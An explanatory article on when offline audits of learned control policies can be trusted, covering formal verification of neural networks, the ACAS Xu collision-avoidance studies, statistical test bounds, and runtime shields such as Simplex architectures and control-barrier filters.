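# Runtime monitoring of learned policies and when a prior offline audit can be trusted

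## What are offline audits and runtime monitors, and why are both used?

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the component that maps observations to actions. A delivery robot's policy turns camera images and distance readings into a speed, and a language-model agent's policy turns a conversation and a set of tools into the next tool call. A learned policy gets this mapping from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read through. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that such networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and can fail on inputs crafted by an adversary.

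Engineers can look for these failures before deployment with an offline audit, which is any examination of the system, from a test campaign to a formal proof. They can also look for them during operation with a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the policy, observes the system, and checks whether a stated condition holds. Engineers use both mainly because the two methods miss different failures.

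Offline audits and runtime monitors both need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Be careful around people" is too vague to check. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must reach the break room at least once. They write these requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or next.

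Audits against a specification vary widely in strength. A test campaign runs the system on chosen cases. Falsification searches for a case that breaks the specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Verification, the strongest kind, proves mathematically that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Its value depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that any property it reports as true is true.

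### All runs of a model, one run of the real system

Proofs and monitors differ partly in coverage. In his lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), Bollig contrasts monitoring with model checking, a form of verification that explores every possible execution of a model, including infinite ones, and gives a verdict about all of them. A monitor observes only the beginning of one execution, so it needs three verdicts: true, false, and undecided.

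A monitor often returns "undecided". If the specification is that no error ever occurs, one error is enough to show a violation, but the monitor cannot return "true" just because a thousand hours have passed without one, since an error may still occur later. It can return "true" early only if somebody has already established, from a model of the system, that no error is possible from then on. Bollig therefore treats offline analysis as the usual way to construct monitors and to show that they are correct.

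The proof covers only a mathematical model of the robot, the floor and the obstacle. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes an assumption as the bridge between the model and the real system. It states that if the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for this system in this environment, then the real system has the property. If the assumptions don't hold, the proof is still correct about the model but guarantees nothing about the real system. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) likewise says "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

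A monitor, by contrast, works on sensor readings from the actual machine, but only from the current run up to the present moment. Mitsch and Platzer combine offline proof with monitoring by having a monitor check whether the current run still fits the verified model. As long as it does, the offline proof applies to that run. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly concludes that verification in general should also produce monitors and constraints for use after deployment, because nobody can anticipate every operating condition at design time.

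### Shields, fallback controllers and recoverable states

Some runtime monitors only raise an alarm, and someone else has to act on it. A shield is a runtime monitor that can also block or replace the policy's action. Control engineers call it a safety filter, and the wider field is called runtime assurance. Usually, when the shield blocks an action, a fallback controller takes over. This controller is simpler than the policy and is verified separately.

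*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case from May 2016 in which a human pilot took the place of the policy. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

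The system had to act while pulling up could still work. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe from there. A shield has to keep the system inside the recoverable states, which is stricter than avoiding harm at this instant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. Whether a state is recoverable depends on how the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system it acts on, behaves over time.

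### A robot approaching an obstacle

The following small example comes from *VeriPhy*, in which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) proved it safe symbolically with a theorem prover and then ran it on a real robot. The numbers here are illustrative. A robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V = 2 m/s. Its controller runs at least once every ε = 0.1 s, each time reading the distance and setting a speed v, which stays fixed until the next run. The specification is that d never falls below zero.

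The rule is that the robot may drive, at any speed up to V, only if d ≥ εV, which is 0.2 m. Otherwise it must stop, and stopping takes effect immediately. If d is zero or more at the start, three lines show that it stays there:

1. If the robot stops, v = 0 and d does not change.
2. If it drives, d was at least εV, and in a time of at most ε it covers at most εV, so d remains at or above zero.
3. Each cycle that begins with d ≥ 0 therefore ends with d ≥ 0, and so the next one begins that way too.

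Starting 0.5 m away at full speed, the robot is 0.3 m away after one cycle and 0.1 m away after two. The test then fails, and the robot stops there.

Bohrer and colleagues base their proof on a slightly sharper statement, d ≥ v(ε − t), where t is the time since the controller last ran. It means that the robot always has enough room ahead to keep driving until the cycle ends. Halfway through a cycle at 2 m/s, for example, it must have at least 0.1 m ahead of it. Such a statement, which is true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an invariant.

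This short proof covers every starting distance, every sequence of speeds up to 2 m/s and any number of cycles, which no test campaign could do. The threshold of 0.2 m also comes from the proof. A monitor built from the specification alone would check d ≥ 0 and report a collision only at the moment of impact.

The argument depends on six conditions, though, and it fails if any one of them does. Breaking them one at a time, with the robot at full speed near the threshold, gives the following (a robot "past" the obstacle's face has of course hit it):

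| Condition | Example of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is exact | The sensor reads 3 cm too far, so 0.17 m passes as 0.20 m | 3 cm past the face |
| A control period lasts at most 0.1 s | One cycle takes 0.15 s, starting at 0.20 m | 10 cm past |
| The obstacle is stationary | It approaches at 1 m/s, starting at 0.20 m | Contact after 0.07 s |
| Stopping is immediate | The brakes manage 4 m/s² and receive the command at 0.19 m | 31 cm past |
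| Arithmetic is exact | Rounding turns 0.1999 m into 0.2 m | 0.1 mm past |
| The code matches the model | The code compares a distance in centimetres with a threshold in metres, so 5 cm passes the test | 15 cm past |

The braking row uses the earlier example of the car and the wall. A vehicle moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Here that distance is 0.5 m, so a threshold of 0.2 m would trigger braking too late.

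Some of these conditions are false for every real robot, and the people who write such models know it. Mitsch and Platzer defend the practice by arguing that a result about a simplified model is more useful than a failed attempt on a realistic one. Margin makes the simplification tolerable. It is the amount by which a verified quantity clears the threshold at which the property would fail. A robot that sets off from exactly 0.2 m at full speed has no margin, so even a rounding error of a tenth of a millimetre matters in the table. Raising the threshold to 0.25 m would absorb the rounding error and the 3 cm sensor error, but not the slow cycle, which needs 0.3 m.

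Bohrer and colleagues did the same accounting for a real robot. Its distance sensor was off by up to 3 cm, its control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, and it needed about 2.5 cm to stop from its top speed of 25 cm/s. They set ε to the longest cycle and built the stopping distance into the sensed distance, so the robot behaved almost as if it stopped instantly. This works because the robot is slow, and at 2 m/s the allowance would have to be far larger.

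Published work often leaves such conditions unstated. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about the behaviour of neural networks were rare, even where the system contained one. The survey covers only what the papers state, so it doesn't show how many deployed systems have failed because an assumption was left unstated. Still, readers who want to know when a proof applies will often have to work out some of its assumptions themselves.

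### Auditing the policy or auditing the shield

The three-line argument is an audit of the shield, and it holds however the robot chooses its speed. The choice could come from a neural network, a joystick or a random-number generator, and d would still stay at or above zero as long as the rule is applied to that choice before it reaches the motors.

An audit would instead verify the policy itself. Suppose a network N takes the distance and returns a speed, with no shield behind it. The audit would have to prove something like N(d) ≤ d/ε for every distance the robot can meet, so that the chosen speed never carries it further than the space available. This is much harder to prove, and because the proof applies only to one set of trained parameters, any retraining voids it. However, a network that satisfies the bound may move forward at 1 m/s from 0.1 m, where the cruder rule makes the robot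 stop.

There is a strong case for auditing the shield when a system's learned part changes often. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the policy grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the policy changes. Bohrer and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to maximum speed near an obstacle, and the shield overrode it. On the real robot, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away.

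A robot that refuses every command to move is safe but useless, and an audit of the shield doesn't show whether the policy does its job. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against treating a shield as a substitute for some confidence in the policy itself. The policy can be swapped freely only under certain conditions, which the draft *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) aims to state exactly. One condition that is easy to overlook in a real installation is that the policy must have no other channel to the actuators. If a maintenance mode sends speeds straight to the motors, the robot is unprotected even though the proof still holds.

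### Three ways an audit can fail to apply

An audit may be wrong because the verifier has a bug or the specification omits something that matters. Even a sound audit of the right property can fail to apply in three ways.

The world can differ from the assumptions. The sensor may drift, the cycle may run long, the floor may be wet, or the obstacle may be a person walking towards the robot. The first four rows of the table are differences of this kind. A monitor can often detect them, since many leave traces in the timing or in successive readings, but detection does not restore the guarantee. If the obstacle keeps coming, it will hit the robot even after the robot has stopped correctly. Bohrer and colleagues say that their own system's fallback is a best effort once the physical assumptions fail.

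The deployed computation can differ from the verified one. The verified model is the mathematical object the verifier proved something about, typically using exact real numbers. The deployed model is the computation that runs, including its number format, compiler, hardware and order of operations. A difference between the two that could change whether the property holds is a verifier-executor mismatch, and the last two rows of the table are examples. For the robot's single comparison, the mismatch may amount to a fraction of a millimetre. For a neural network, its effect is harder to determine because the network chains together millions of multiplications and additions.

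The robot may also be running a different model from the one that was audited, because teams retrain networks, push updates, roll them back and copy the wrong file. The list of six conditions doesn't include the requirement that the two match because it is so obvious that people seldom write it down. An audit of the shield remains valid if the policy changes, but not if the shield itself changes. Behaviour doesn't reliably show which model is running. An unaudited network may keep a safe distance from every obstacle for weeks, and a monitor that checks only distance would not detect the change. The operator therefore needs evidence of which file the robot has loaded.

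## What does an offline audit of a learned policy establish?

Calling a learned policy "verified" means little without five details: the artefact the auditors examined, the arithmetic they assumed, the specification they checked, the inputs they covered, and their assumptions about the environment.

A tiny network is enough to show why each part matters. Suppose it controls the flow of water into a tank. Its input x is the water level in metres, and its output y is the inflow in litres per second:

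h = ReLU(2x − 1), y = 3 − h

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns a negative number into zero and leaves any other number unchanged. The auditors claim that the inflow is positive at every level from 0 to 1.5 m.

| Part of the claim | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The network with exactly these weights | A retrained copy computes y = 1.5 − h, which is −0.5 at a level of 1.5 m |
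| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers | The computer rounds, so the pump receives a slightly different number from the one in the proof |
| Specification | y > 0 | A reader takes "verified" to mean that the tank cannot overflow |
| Input set | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 | At x = 2 the inflow is zero |
| Environment | The gauge shows the true level | The gauge sticks at 1 m, and the pump delivers 2 litres a second into a full tank |

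### Proving a bound with intervals

Interval bound propagation passes the whole range of water levels through the network, one operation at a time:

1. x lies in [0, 1.5], so 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 2].
2. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so h lies in [0, 2].
3. y = 3 − h is smallest when h is largest, so y lies in [1, 3].

This proves that y is positive, with a margin of 1. In a larger network, each neuron adds up many weighted inputs. The lower bound of the sum uses the lower end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

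The bounds are exact here, since y reaches both 1 and 3, but usually they are too wide. If we add a second neuron, g = ReLU(1 − 2x), and set y = 3 − h − g, then g lies in [0, 1] over the same levels. The interval method now puts y in [0, 3] and can no longer prove that y is positive, even though y never falls below 1. The neuron h reaches 2 only when the level is 1.5 m, where g is zero, and g reaches 1 only when the tank is empty, where h is zero. The interval method bounds h and g separately, so it allows for both maxima at once.

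An over-approximation is a computed range that contains every possible output of the network and perhaps some impossible ones. A property that holds for the whole range also holds for the real outputs. If the proof fails, the auditor can't tell whether the network violates the property or the bounds are too loose, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it declares every true property true. Interval propagation is sound but not complete. It is hard to make a verifier both sound and complete, but easy to make one complete if it doesn't have to be sound. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexample.

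Splitting the input range can recover the lost proof. From 0 to 0.5 m, h is always zero, so y is at least 2. From 0.5 to 1.5 m, g is always zero, so y is at least 1. Verifiers automate this with branch-and-bound. They bound the output on each piece, discard the pieces they have proved, and split the rest again.

They can also use linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron with a sloping line instead of a constant to keep track of how the neuron depends on x. Over the whole range, h ≤ 4x/3 and g ≤ 1 − 2x/3. Adding these gives h + g ≤ 1 + 2x/3, which is at most 2, so y is shown to be at least 1 without any splitting.

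### How far verification scales

A ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier. On networks with 300 ReLUs, the paper's solver often had to split only about a tenth of them into cases before the bounds determined the rest.

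The tools have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best ones have converged on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors. On the benchmark that Katz and colleagues used, verification originally took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

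The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't show what an auditor can prove, because difficulty also depends on how large a set of inputs the claim covers. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses vision transformers that its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. These classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the claim covers changes of at most one brightness step in 255 per pixel value. A third benchmark requires proofs over a control system's entire bounded state space, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and its systems have two to six state variables.

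Verifiers are software too, and they have bugs. Under their strict scoring rule, Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples from three of the seven tools. Most came from a sampling-based tool whose author describes its proofs as unsound, but five came from the second-placed tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

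α,β-CROWN came first again in the following year's contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers tightened the test for counterexamples because the old allowance for rounding could in principle let two contradictory answers both count as correct. They still call neural-network verification an open problem.

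### What Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu

The benchmark above comes from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the ownship, on how to avoid another, the intruder. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Its developers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes.

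Each network takes as input the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to run based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

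Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of which they describe in words:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
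| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

They proved the three remaining properties, each on a single network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in total.

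A failed verification can mean that either the network or the specification is wrong, and the two violated properties include one case of each. The violation in the last row came from a real discrepancy between a network and the table it was meant to reproduce, and the remedy was to retrain the network. In the second row, the specification was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and on reflection this was acceptable even with a distant intruder.

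Other proofs about these networks cover much smaller sets of inputs. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe grouping inputs with known correct advisories into clusters and using a verifier to check whether the network gives the right advisory throughout each cluster's region. They obtained guarantees for 177 regions, proving that the network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 of them and ruling out only particular wrong advisories in the other 52. They call this evidence conditional and propose a runtime guard that takes fail-safe action when an input falls outside the proved regions.

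### From the network to the closed loop

Each of these properties concerns the advisory that a network produces from five numbers in a single run. None of them covers whether the aircraft will stay apart, which depends on how the aircraft respond to a whole series of advisories. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

In the tank example, the first network's inflow is positive at every level up to 1.5 m, but the water level also depends on the drain. If the drain removes 2 litres a second, the level settles at 1 m, where the inflow is also 2 litres a second. If it removes only half a litre a second, the level climbs to 1.75 m, outside the range that the auditors covered. To prove that the level never passes 1.5 m, the auditors would also have to assume that the drain removes at least 1 litre a second at that level, which they could not learn by examining the network.

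Auditors can sometimes verify the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car with a neural network that recognises traffic lights. One proof shows that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network outputs red. A second shows that the network outputs red for every image in certain regions around known pictures of red lights. Together they prove that the car stops for a red light, but only if the camera image falls in one of those regions.

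When the parts are harder to separate, auditors use reachability analysis, which computes the set of states the closed loop can enter over time. Over-approximation is a bigger problem here because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous one. Suppose the robot from the earlier example starts between 0.4 and 0.5 m from the obstacle and every tenth of a second sets its speed, in metres per second, to twice the distance in metres. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the obstacle. Simple intervals treat distance and speed as independent, so they pair the shortest distance with the highest speed. After one step they give a range of 0.30 to 0.42 m, when the true range is 0.32 to 0.40 m. After six steps the computed range includes distances below zero, so the analysis reports a possible collision even though the robot cannot collide.

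### The closed-loop study of ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype's closed loop was safe. They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would have to operate under much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and checked for this once per second.

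Their method avoids reasoning about the inside of the networks. It rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them on, so that each network has only finitely many possible inputs and the auditors can simply run it on the ones they need. They then work backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
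2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the ones in which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that the system cannot reach that set, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 km), where an encounter begins.

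In the second case, the search has found a route to a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran replay that route on the original system, without rounding. If the original system is safe on that route, they use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder at 1,113 feet per second approached an ownship flying at 140. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away, and the aircraft passed within about 310 feet of each other.

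In a second, more worrying case, the intruder was catching up from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship was already moving clear of its path. The system ordered a right turn, which took the ownship back into the intruder's path, and a minute after the start the two aircraft were about 250 feet apart. This near-collision would not have happened without the system. In a third case, with a much slower intruder, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the near-collision that followed.

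The audit proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using 3.7 million cases and taking about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the system with the rounding step, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to fly that version. The audit found another collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

These results concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence about any ACAS Xu system in service. But they do show that networks can pass many sensible checks on their individual outputs and still fail at collision avoidance. An auditor who wants to claim that aircraft will not collide also has to analyse how the aircraft move in response to those outputs.

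### What a clean test campaign establishes

For many policies, no verifier can yet prove the property that matters, so testing is the only audit available, and it provides statistical evidence. If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a policy passes all n trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

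An audit of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, because a policy that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes three million such trials, and strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the policy changes.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from one drive are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. If engineers fix a failure and rerun the same scenarios, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, since they have adjusted the policy to those scenarios.

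The bound also applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. For example, a robot that always fails on wet floors might be tested in a building where one trial in 3,000 crosses one. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, and the bound of 0.1 per cent is correct for that building. In a building where a tenth of the trips cross a wet floor, its failure rate will be 10 per cent, a hundred times the bound. An adversary who chooses the inputs can make it fail even more often.

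Bak and Tran compared their search with random simulation of the same system. They drew starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or seven in all 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no near-collisions. A team that had run only one of those 93 batches could correctly have claimed a failure rate below two in a million, even though the system has known routes to a collision.

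The failures found in simulation also clustered where the ownship was slow and the intruder was fast. In the converging encounters, no simulated near-collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found one with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

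## How does a shield keep a learned policy within safe limits?

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, so engineers don't have to find every failure in advance. Simulation missed some of the ACAS Xu prototype's failures. Designers of a shield need a test for recoverable states and a safe alternative to any action the shield refuses, and shield designs differ mainly in how they obtain these.

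### Switching to a fallback in time

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to upgrade control software safely on a running system. As Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe it, an unverified controller (here, the policy) normally runs the system, a verified fallback controller stands by, and switching logic chooses between them. Each control cycle goes as follows:

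1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The switching logic predicts where the system could be at the end of the cycle if it carried out that action.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the action goes through.
4. If any of them is not, the fallback takes over.

A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the shield accepts only actions that end in a recoverable state and the fallback keeps the system safe from there.

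The robot with the 4 m/s² brakes needs v²/(2a) = 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. It also travels 0.2 m before the next check, so the switching logic accepts another cycle at 2 m/s only if the obstacle is at least 0.7 m away. If the policy proposes full speed at 0.69 m, the fallback brakes at once and the robot stops 0.19 m from the obstacle.

A single formula describes the recoverable states here, but few real systems are this simple. Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for computing these states offline scale badly with the number of variables and often leave out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the shield can simulate the fallback during operation. It predicts the fallback's path from the next state and checks that the path stays safe and ends somewhere the system can remain indefinitely, such as at a standstill. This handles a changing environment better, but a long prediction is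 more sensitive to noise and model errors. A simulation also checks only selected moments, so it can miss a violation between them.

If the computed set of recoverable states is too small, the fallback interrupts the policy unnecessarily. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues illustrate this with two connected water tanks in an earlier paper, *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. Water flows into the left tank and drains from the right one. Neither level may exceed 0.8 m, and if the right level falls below 0.12 m, it must return to 0.3 m within 30 time units. The fallback opens the inflow when the right level is below 0.35 m and closes it when the left level is above 0.7 m.

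The offline proof covered the levels that the fallback reaches from a small range of starting levels. A policy that fills the tanks differently soon leaves this region, even if the fallback could easily keep the levels safe. The system then tries to prove, while running, that the fallback would be safe from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds the state to the region. The region grew over 500 control cycles to fit whichever policy was running. The 2025 version adds a repair step that, when this proof fails, searches for a short sequence of commands leading back to the known region.

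### What the fallback must be able to do

A delivery robot's fallback can be to stop and stay where it is. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height. A spacecraft's might be to enter an orbit that avoids other craft, provided it has enough fuel to get there. For some systems, finding a fallback and proving it safe is the hardest part of the design. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the original work on Simplex, and many recent papers, assume that a verified fallback exists. Without that verification, the architecture has no safety guarantee.

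A fallback can also be dangerous. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 pilot, has only that one recovery manoeuvre, which includes a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The manoeuvre starts when the predicted recovery path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain in the system's stored elevation data. Pulling up during aerial refuelling could cause an accident. If the navigation sensors failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

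According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The manoeuvre must not start during refuelling or landing, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot has no automatic protection in those situations, so anyone relying on the shield has to count them as outside its coverage.

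The second requirement, not to interfere, determined how late the system acts. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The engineers used the pilots' timing and ratings to decide when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. It does not count as one if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

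The F-16 rescue is good evidence that the design can work in service, but a single case cannot establish a failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system is 98 per cent reliable and that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust. If the figure means that one in fifty needed recoveries fails, the system is still valuable as a backup to a trained pilot, but it would be poor as the only protection for a policy that often flies towards the ground.

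### Doing without a verified fallback

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, answer the objection that a verified fallback is often unavailable. In their design, the fallback is an unverified planner, and a trusted decision module checks each of its plans during operation:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The planner extends it into a complete plan, which starts with the proposed command and ends with one that the system can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
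3. The decision module simulates the plan. If disturbances are possible, it computes every state that the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s, and the planner always proposes one more cycle at full speed followed by braking. This plan needs 0.7 m, so the module accepts it, and the robot drives until it is 0.8 m from the obstacle. The module accepts the next plan too, which brings the robot to 0.6 m. It then rejects the third plan and follows the rest of the second, which is to brake. The robot stops 0.1 m from the obstacle. It would have done the same if the planner had crashed or proposed nonsense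 instead of a third plan.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the policy and planner output. This holds because the system starts with a safe plan, the remainder of a safe plan is also safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. Since a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, they prove a second one about performance. The policy keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe.

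In one case study, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two collided when the networks had direct control. With the decision module in place, all 15 crossed in a pattern resembling a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

This design makes the fallback much easier to build, but someone still has to establish that the decision module is correct, that its model is accurate, and that the system has a safe plan before it starts. The checks must also finish quickly enough. A slow check doesn't endanger the system, but it leaves the policy with little control because the stored plan keeps taking over.

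### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

If the shield returns control to the policy as soon as the state is recoverable again, the policy may immediately push back towards the limit, causing control to alternate rapidly between the two. This is called chatter, and it wears out actuators. Auto GCAS avoids it by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

A control-barrier filter avoids the switch altogether by making the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Its designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more exactly in the states where the system should remain. The filter then requires

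dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it must fall. At h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout a run, h can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive whenever h(0) is positive.

At each moment, the filter finds the action nearest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the condition, usually by minimising the squared difference. For the robot with immediate stopping, h can be the distance d to the obstacle. Driving towards it at speed v gives dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With γ = 2 per second and d = 0.5 m, the limit is 1.0 m/s. The filter would reduce a proposed speed of 1.8 m/s to 1.0 m/s and leave a proposed 0.7 m/s unchanged.

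The rule from the first example intervened only below 0.2 m, so it would have allowed 1.8 m/s at this distance. The filter intervenes earlier but less abruptly, and at 0.1 m it still lets the robot move forward at 0.2 m/s. A larger γ allows higher speeds at the same distance. But the condition assumes continuous control, while the robot sets its speed once per cycle of ε seconds. Starting at distance d, it can cover γεd before the next correction, so γε must be at most 1. With ε = 0.1 s, a γ of 12 would let the robot travel 0.12 m when it is 0.1 m from the obstacle.

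Choosing h is much harder when the system has inertia. The robot with real brakes may be moving too fast to satisfy v ≤ γd however hard it brakes, so h = d no longer works. A better choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Full braking keeps this h constant, so a permitted action always exists while h is zero or more. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, h is 0.375 m, and with γ = 2 the filter requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², a quarter of what switching to the fallback would apply.

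Adding limits can leave the filter with no action that satisfies them all. If the obstacle is 0.2 m away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, the first filter requires the robot to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. If a wall is directly behind the robot, no speed satisfies both limits. The robot can also get stuck even when the limits don't conflict. If its destination lies beyond the obstacle and the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the robot ends up almost stationary in front of the obstacle, because the filter finds the nearest safe action at each moment but doesn't plan a way round.

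### Computing the permitted actions from a model

If a system has a limited number of states and actions, a program can work out in advance which actions to permit. Suppose the robot moves along a row of cells. In each step it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step, up to a maximum of three, and then it moves that many cells. It crashes if it moves further than the number of free cells ahead. The program works backwards from the crashes:

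1. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2 or 3, or with one free cell and a speed of 3, every choice causes a crash. The program deletes these three states.
2. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the robot can slow to 2 without crashing, but this takes it to a deleted state. The program deletes this state as well.
3. No other state is forced into a crash or a deleted state, so the program stops.

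The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to the remaining states. For instance, with three free cells and a speed of 2, the robot may keep its speed or slow down, but may not speed up to 3. This shield is safe and blocks no action unnecessarily.

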